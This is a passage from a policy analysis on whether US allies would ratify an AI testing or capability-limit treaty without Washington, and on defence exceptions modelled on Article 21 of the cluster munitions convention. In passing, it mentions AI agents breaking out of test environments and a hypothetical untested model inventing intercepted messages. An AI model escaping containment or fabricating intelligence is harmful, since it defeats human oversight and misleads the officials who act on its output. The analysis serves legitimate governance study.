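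Burnham's two announcements are compatible if the global standards are voluntary or cover only commercial models. They would conflict if a treaty restricted military AI or the models that both countries' forces used. The partnership also gives Washington new leverage over British AI regulation, which had no obvious connection with defence until September. An American official who disliked a British testing law could now slow the two governments' joint work on military AI without touching NATO or the nuclear relationship.

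Britain is also under pressure to adopt AI rules. In late November the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham about the risks of AI, and a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham then told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could cause significant harm, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker 2026). The British institute has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other public body, so evaluators elsewhere would gain a lot if Britain joined. Other allies therefore have reason to want Britain in a testing treaty, and perhaps to delay one until after the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

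### Who would join which agreement

This ranking assumes that Washington still opposes the treaty when it opens for signature, that each country's own agency does the testing, that armed forces are exempt, and that the treaty takes effect only after a large group of countries has ratified it. The odds that each ally would ratify within about three years are rough judgments, not calculations.

| Ally | Declaration that Washington rejects | Testing treaty | Capability-limit treaty |
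|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Many members would sign | About 50% | Under 5% |
| Canada | Would sign | About 40% | Under 5% |
| Britain | Might sign, after trying to bring Washington in | About 20% | Under 5% |
| South Korea | Would sign a mild one | About 15% | Under 5% |
| Japan | Would sign a mild one | About 10% | Under 5% |

The EU comes first because it already has the necessary law, can retaliate as a bloc and can join by majority vote. Its odds of joining are no higher than even because European governments have been loosening their AI rules to help their own industries, and a treaty would make that harder. Norway, which is outside the EU but helped launch the September call and follows much EU law, would probably join at about the same time.

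Whether Canada would join depends mostly on what the EU does. If the EU ratified, there might be about a 60% chance that Canada would follow, because it could share standards with the EU and Washington would have to pressure a larger group. If the EU held back, the chance would be perhaps 20%, since Canada would face American trade pressure almost alone. With even odds that the EU ratifies, Canada's overall chance is 40%. Carney's enthusiasm matters less to this estimate than the fact that three-quarters of Canada's exports go to the United States.

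Britain ranks below Canada in likelihood of joining, although it trades less with the United States and has its own nuclear weapons. Its leaders have committed to an agreement that includes Washington, and they are deepening military cooperation with the United States on AI. A failed summit in Manchester would change this, because Burnham could then say that Britain had tried to bring Trump in and was entitled to go ahead without him.

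The order of South Korea and Japan is much less certain. South Korea already has binding duties for developers, and it ratified the criminal court's treaty soon after Washington renounced it. It also endorsed military AI principles that the United States refused to endorse. But its promise on digital rules is more explicit than Japan's, and Lee needs Trump for diplomacy with North Korea. Japan would need a new kind of law, and Takaichi has avoided even the declarations of autumn 2026. Japan would move up several places if Washington quietly promised not to object, as it did before Japan signed the landmine treaty.

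All of these allies are unlikely to join a treaty that limits AI capabilities. Its controls on chips and training runs would directly disrupt defence cooperation and hinder French and South Korean plans to build strong models of their own. The allies best placed to withstand American pressure might even be the least likely to join, because they have the most ambition to compete. Allies would be more likely to join if more leaders came to see superintelligence as a threat to their countries' survival.

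## Treaty exceptions that would let an ally keep working with the United States

US allies would find it much easier to ratify an AI treaty if their forces could keep using American software and working with American troops. Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention, the interoperability clause, solved a similar problem by letting members fight alongside non-members. An AI treaty would need several such exceptions, because allies use AI in many more parts of their joint work than any one type of bomb.

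| Alliance work | Possible exception | Cost to the treaty | Would it satisfy Washington? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying American models for defence | Armed forces may use models that no treaty evaluator has tested | Nobody outside the military checks those models | Probably |
| Hosting American-owned data centres | Hosting a data centre does not count as assisting the developer that uses it | Developers could train untested models on members' territory | Probably, under a testing treaty |
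| Sharing intelligence produced with AI | The treaty does not cover foreign models' output used for security, and members may keep a partner's secrets | Members would not hear about some serious failures | Very likely |
| Joint command systems | A clause on the model of Article 21 | Members' troops would rely on untested models that Americans chose | Mostly |
| Enforcing treaty limits on American firms | Members accept US government tests as equivalent to their own | A non-member would decide how strict the tests are | Uncertain |

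### Sharing intelligence

An American agency might use an untested frontier model to translate and summarise intercepted messages, then send the summary to Ottawa. If the treaty forbade members to use untested models, a Canadian analyst who relied on the summary might break it. If the treaty also required members to report serious incidents, and Canadian officers acted on a message the model had invented, Canada would have to tell the other members, who might include Kenya or Kazakhstan.

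Intelligence partners usually forbid a service from passing on what it has received unless the sender agrees. Scher and colleagues mention this rule, the "originator control principle", which may apply even to sharing with an oversight body.

The exception would therefore need two parts. The first would resemble an exemption in the EU AI Act, which does not apply to AI systems outside the EU market whose output people in the EU use only for defence or national security. The second would let members withhold information that a partner had given them in confidence. Other members might then not learn of a fault that also affected their own systems. Members could reduce this risk by reporting the fault without its source, for example by warning that a certain kind of model had invented messages. Washington would very likely accept the exception because it would keep control of its own secrets.

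### Enforcing limits on American firms

The most promising exception to a testing treaty's market rules would let Canada accept a US government body's tests of a new American model instead of running its own tests. Foreign evaluators would then not need access to the model or an American export licence to test it.

Washington could approve weak tests, and every member would have to accept the results. The treaty could let members withdraw recognition if American standards fell, but they would need to know what those standards were. The Trump administration has kept the details of its review framework secret, so allies could not yet judge whether its tests were good enough.

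Even this exception might not satisfy Washington, which objects to foreign governments setting any conditions for American companies. Washington could also make an ally's access to American models conditional on staying out of a testing treaty. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), states that depend on foreign models may have to accept conditions for continued access, such as limits on technology cooperation with China or commitments on security and procurement.

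### What existing AI instruments exclude

Allied governments have already written defence exceptions into their own AI rules. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems that companies sell, or anyone uses, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The text and official notes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, also settle three mixed cases:

- A system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act.
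- If an army adopts a civilian system for military purposes, that use falls outside the Act, even if the army changes nothing.
- If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, it must comply for that use.

Torregrosa Basco (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, traces the changes on military AI to last-minute objections from EU member states, which feared the original text would make European companies less competitive. The EU also has limited power over defence, which its members control. European governments therefore had their own reasons to want this exception, regardless of Washington's view.

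The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence matters from its scope (Council of Europe, 2024). It also lets each member choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The European Commission (2025) attributes the defence exclusion to the Council's founding statute. Governments negotiating an AI treaty outside the Council would not have that limit, so they would have to decide how much to exclude.

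The national security exclusion is easier to abuse. SecurityWeek warned that in tense times governments can define almost anything as national security. The AI Act has the same problem because, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out, national security and ordinary public security overlap. A model that helps both an intelligence service and the police could be hard to classify.

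*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) repeatedly found similar exclusions in other middle powers. It also notes that governments often don't publish their rules on military AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether any exist. Outsiders would have the same difficulty with military AI exempted under a treaty's defence exception.

### When an ally's army uses an untested model

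Suppose Canada has ratified a testing treaty that forbids members to use untested frontier models, requires them to report serious incidents, and bans them from helping anyone else do what it prohibits. The Canadian army then buys a planning assistant built on an American model that no treaty evaluator has examined and that the developer supplies only to the US military and its allies.

**With no exception**, Canada would break the treaty as soon as the army switched the assistant on. Ottawa could ask evaluators to test the model, but it would need Washington's consent to give them access to a classified system. Canadian officers in an American-led headquarters might also breach the treaty, because using the model's advice or feeding it data could count as assistance. Canada would have to withdraw from shared systems, break the treaty or stay out of it. Most allies would stay out, much as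 the umbrella states stayed out of the nuclear ban.

**With a defence exception**, the army could keep the assistant, and Canadian officers could use it alongside Americans. Problems would arise only when the army did civilian work. Canadian troops often help evacuate towns threatened by wildfires, and under a rule like the EU's they could not use the assistant for that until it had passed the tests. Washington would probably be satisfied, since US sales to the Canadian forces and joint operations with them would be unaffected.

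The drawback is that nobody independent would examine the model. This is serious because current safety methods cannot guarantee that frontier models will reliably mitigate risks in military use, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

Under a clause like Article 21, Canada could work with American forces that used the untested model, but could not choose it for its own army. It would have to remove the assistant from its national headquarters. In an American-led headquarters, Canadian officers could act on the assistant's output because an American commander had chosen the assistant.

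| Situation | No exception | Defence exception | Article 21 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's headquarters uses the assistant it bought | Breach | Allowed | Breach |
| Canadian officers act on its output in an American-led headquarters | Probably a breach | Allowed | Allowed |
| Canadian troops use it in a wildfire evacuation | Breach | Breach until tested | Breach |
| The assistant fails dangerously in Canadian hands | Canada must report it | No duty to report | Canada must report it |

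A clause modelled on Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions would be harder to apply to software than to bombs. Only the force that drops a cluster bomb counts as using it, but every officer who logs in to a shared AI system could count as a user. The treaty would have to define the user as the government that decides to deploy the model.

Joint purchases would create another loophole, because Article 21 forbids a member to request the banned weapon only when that member alone controls the choice of weapon. Canada would never have sole control if it bought software with the United States for NORAD, their joint air-defence command.

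Experience with Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention suggests that it lets members' forces keep working with allies outside the treaty but makes members less willing to criticise non-members. The British government said in a 2025 parliamentary debate, published in Westminster Brief's *Cluster Munitions Convention*, that British forces had operated with all their allies since the convention took effect, including in combat. But Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that when a 2015 conference of members condemned any use of cluster munitions "by any actor", Australia, Canada, Lithuania and Britain objected that this conflicted with Article 21. The conference also adopted an action plan under which, as quoted by the disarmament group Article 36, members should condemn documented use by any actor "in conformity with Article 21". Members of an AI treaty could disagree in the same way over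 whether to criticise the Pentagon for using untested models.

Washington would like the permission for joint operations in an Article 21 clause, since it asked for something similar in 2008. It would be less happy about losing sales of untested models to allied forces, or about allies having to discourage the use of those models. Negotiators would therefore probably choose a defence exception, which protects the treaty less well than an Article 21 clause but is simpler and already exists in many allies' own law.

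### Could a defence exception swallow the rule?

The main objection to a defence exception is that an army and a bank can use the same frontier model, so a government could remove a model from the treaty by calling it military. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes several critics who see this problem in the EU's rules. One of them, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi, argues that checking a military system only when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected data and trained it.

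How many models a military exception removes from evaluation depends on its wording. Suppose developers finish ten frontier models in a year and armed forces use eight of them, including one with no civilian customers. If the treaty exempted every model that armed forces use, evaluators would examine only two. If it exempted only models made exclusively for military use, they would examine nine.

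The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, has a narrow exception for military use. If the German army buys a standard network-monitoring tool made for the civilian market, the manufacturer must still follow the rules, according to Lutz Abel's *IT-related legal challenges for defense companies with dual-use products*.

The best reply to the objection is that most duties in a testing treaty would fall on developers before they release a model, not on the armies that use it afterwards. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, developers of the most advanced models must test them, report incidents and protect the models from theft, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. These duties apply once a developer makes the model available in the EU by any route, including downloads and cloud services, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.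 A developer that wants European customers must therefore comply whether or not an army also uses the model.

This reply is strong for models with civilian customers, probably the large majority, because few developers could recover the cost of a frontier model from defence contracts alone. It is weaker for military versions of those models. A developer might pass the tests with one version and then remove safeguards from another for military customers, and the civilian tests would reveal little about the second version. Besliu notes that Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon to drop safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A treaty could require developers to tell evaluators that a modified military version exists, without describing it, but Washington might refuse even that.

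Testing before release also misses accidents inside the developer's laboratory. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the Council of Europe's convention has a similar exclusion. A treaty that copied these exclusions would do little about agents that break out of test environments, one of the dangers that prompted the September call.

### Why a capability-limit treaty leaves least room

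A defence exception would do far more damage to a treaty that limited AI capabilities, since armies could then do the forbidden training runs themselves. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no general exception for defence, but it allows more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, such as military data centres.

The treaty's technical body could also permit larger training runs for activities it considered safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles. But any member of the executive council could veto a permission, and the council would start with only the United States and China as members. If China joined and the United States did not, the German army might need China's consent for a large training run.

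The trade restrictions leave even less room for exceptions. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to non-members. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop non-members from renting their chips or using their models over the internet. If Washington stayed out, these rules would fall mainly on the United States, which has by far the most AI computing power. If the allies exempted the United States, the main target would be China, and the treaty would largely repeat Washington's existing export controls. If China had joined, the exemption would leave almost no country subject to the restrictions.

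The draft is more flexible about intelligence. It encourages members to help detect dangerous AI work in non-member countries but does not require them to, so Dutch intelligence services could decline to look for American chips without breaking the treaty.

The draft's rules on the use of force conflict most seriously with alliances. As a last resort, members may sabotage or destroy AI hardware, including in non-member countries, and the other members agree not to treat such an attack as aggression if it is justified and proportionate. If China, as a member, struck a data centre in Virginia under this rule, Germany would have promised not to regard the strike as aggression, while the NATO treaty would require it to regard an armed attack on the United States as an attack on itself. Germany could keep both promises only if the AI treaty exempted the United States from such attacks, which would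 remove the treaty's final sanction against the leading developer.

Allies could also ask for a treaty that is easy to leave. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice and make a departing state give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke assumes that China and all NATO members sign together, and that a member might leave if an outsider that had been far behind began to catch up. If the United States stayed out, however, an outsider would be ahead from the start. Allied ministers might then find a short notice period reassuring, but Washington could press them to withdraw as soon as they had joined.
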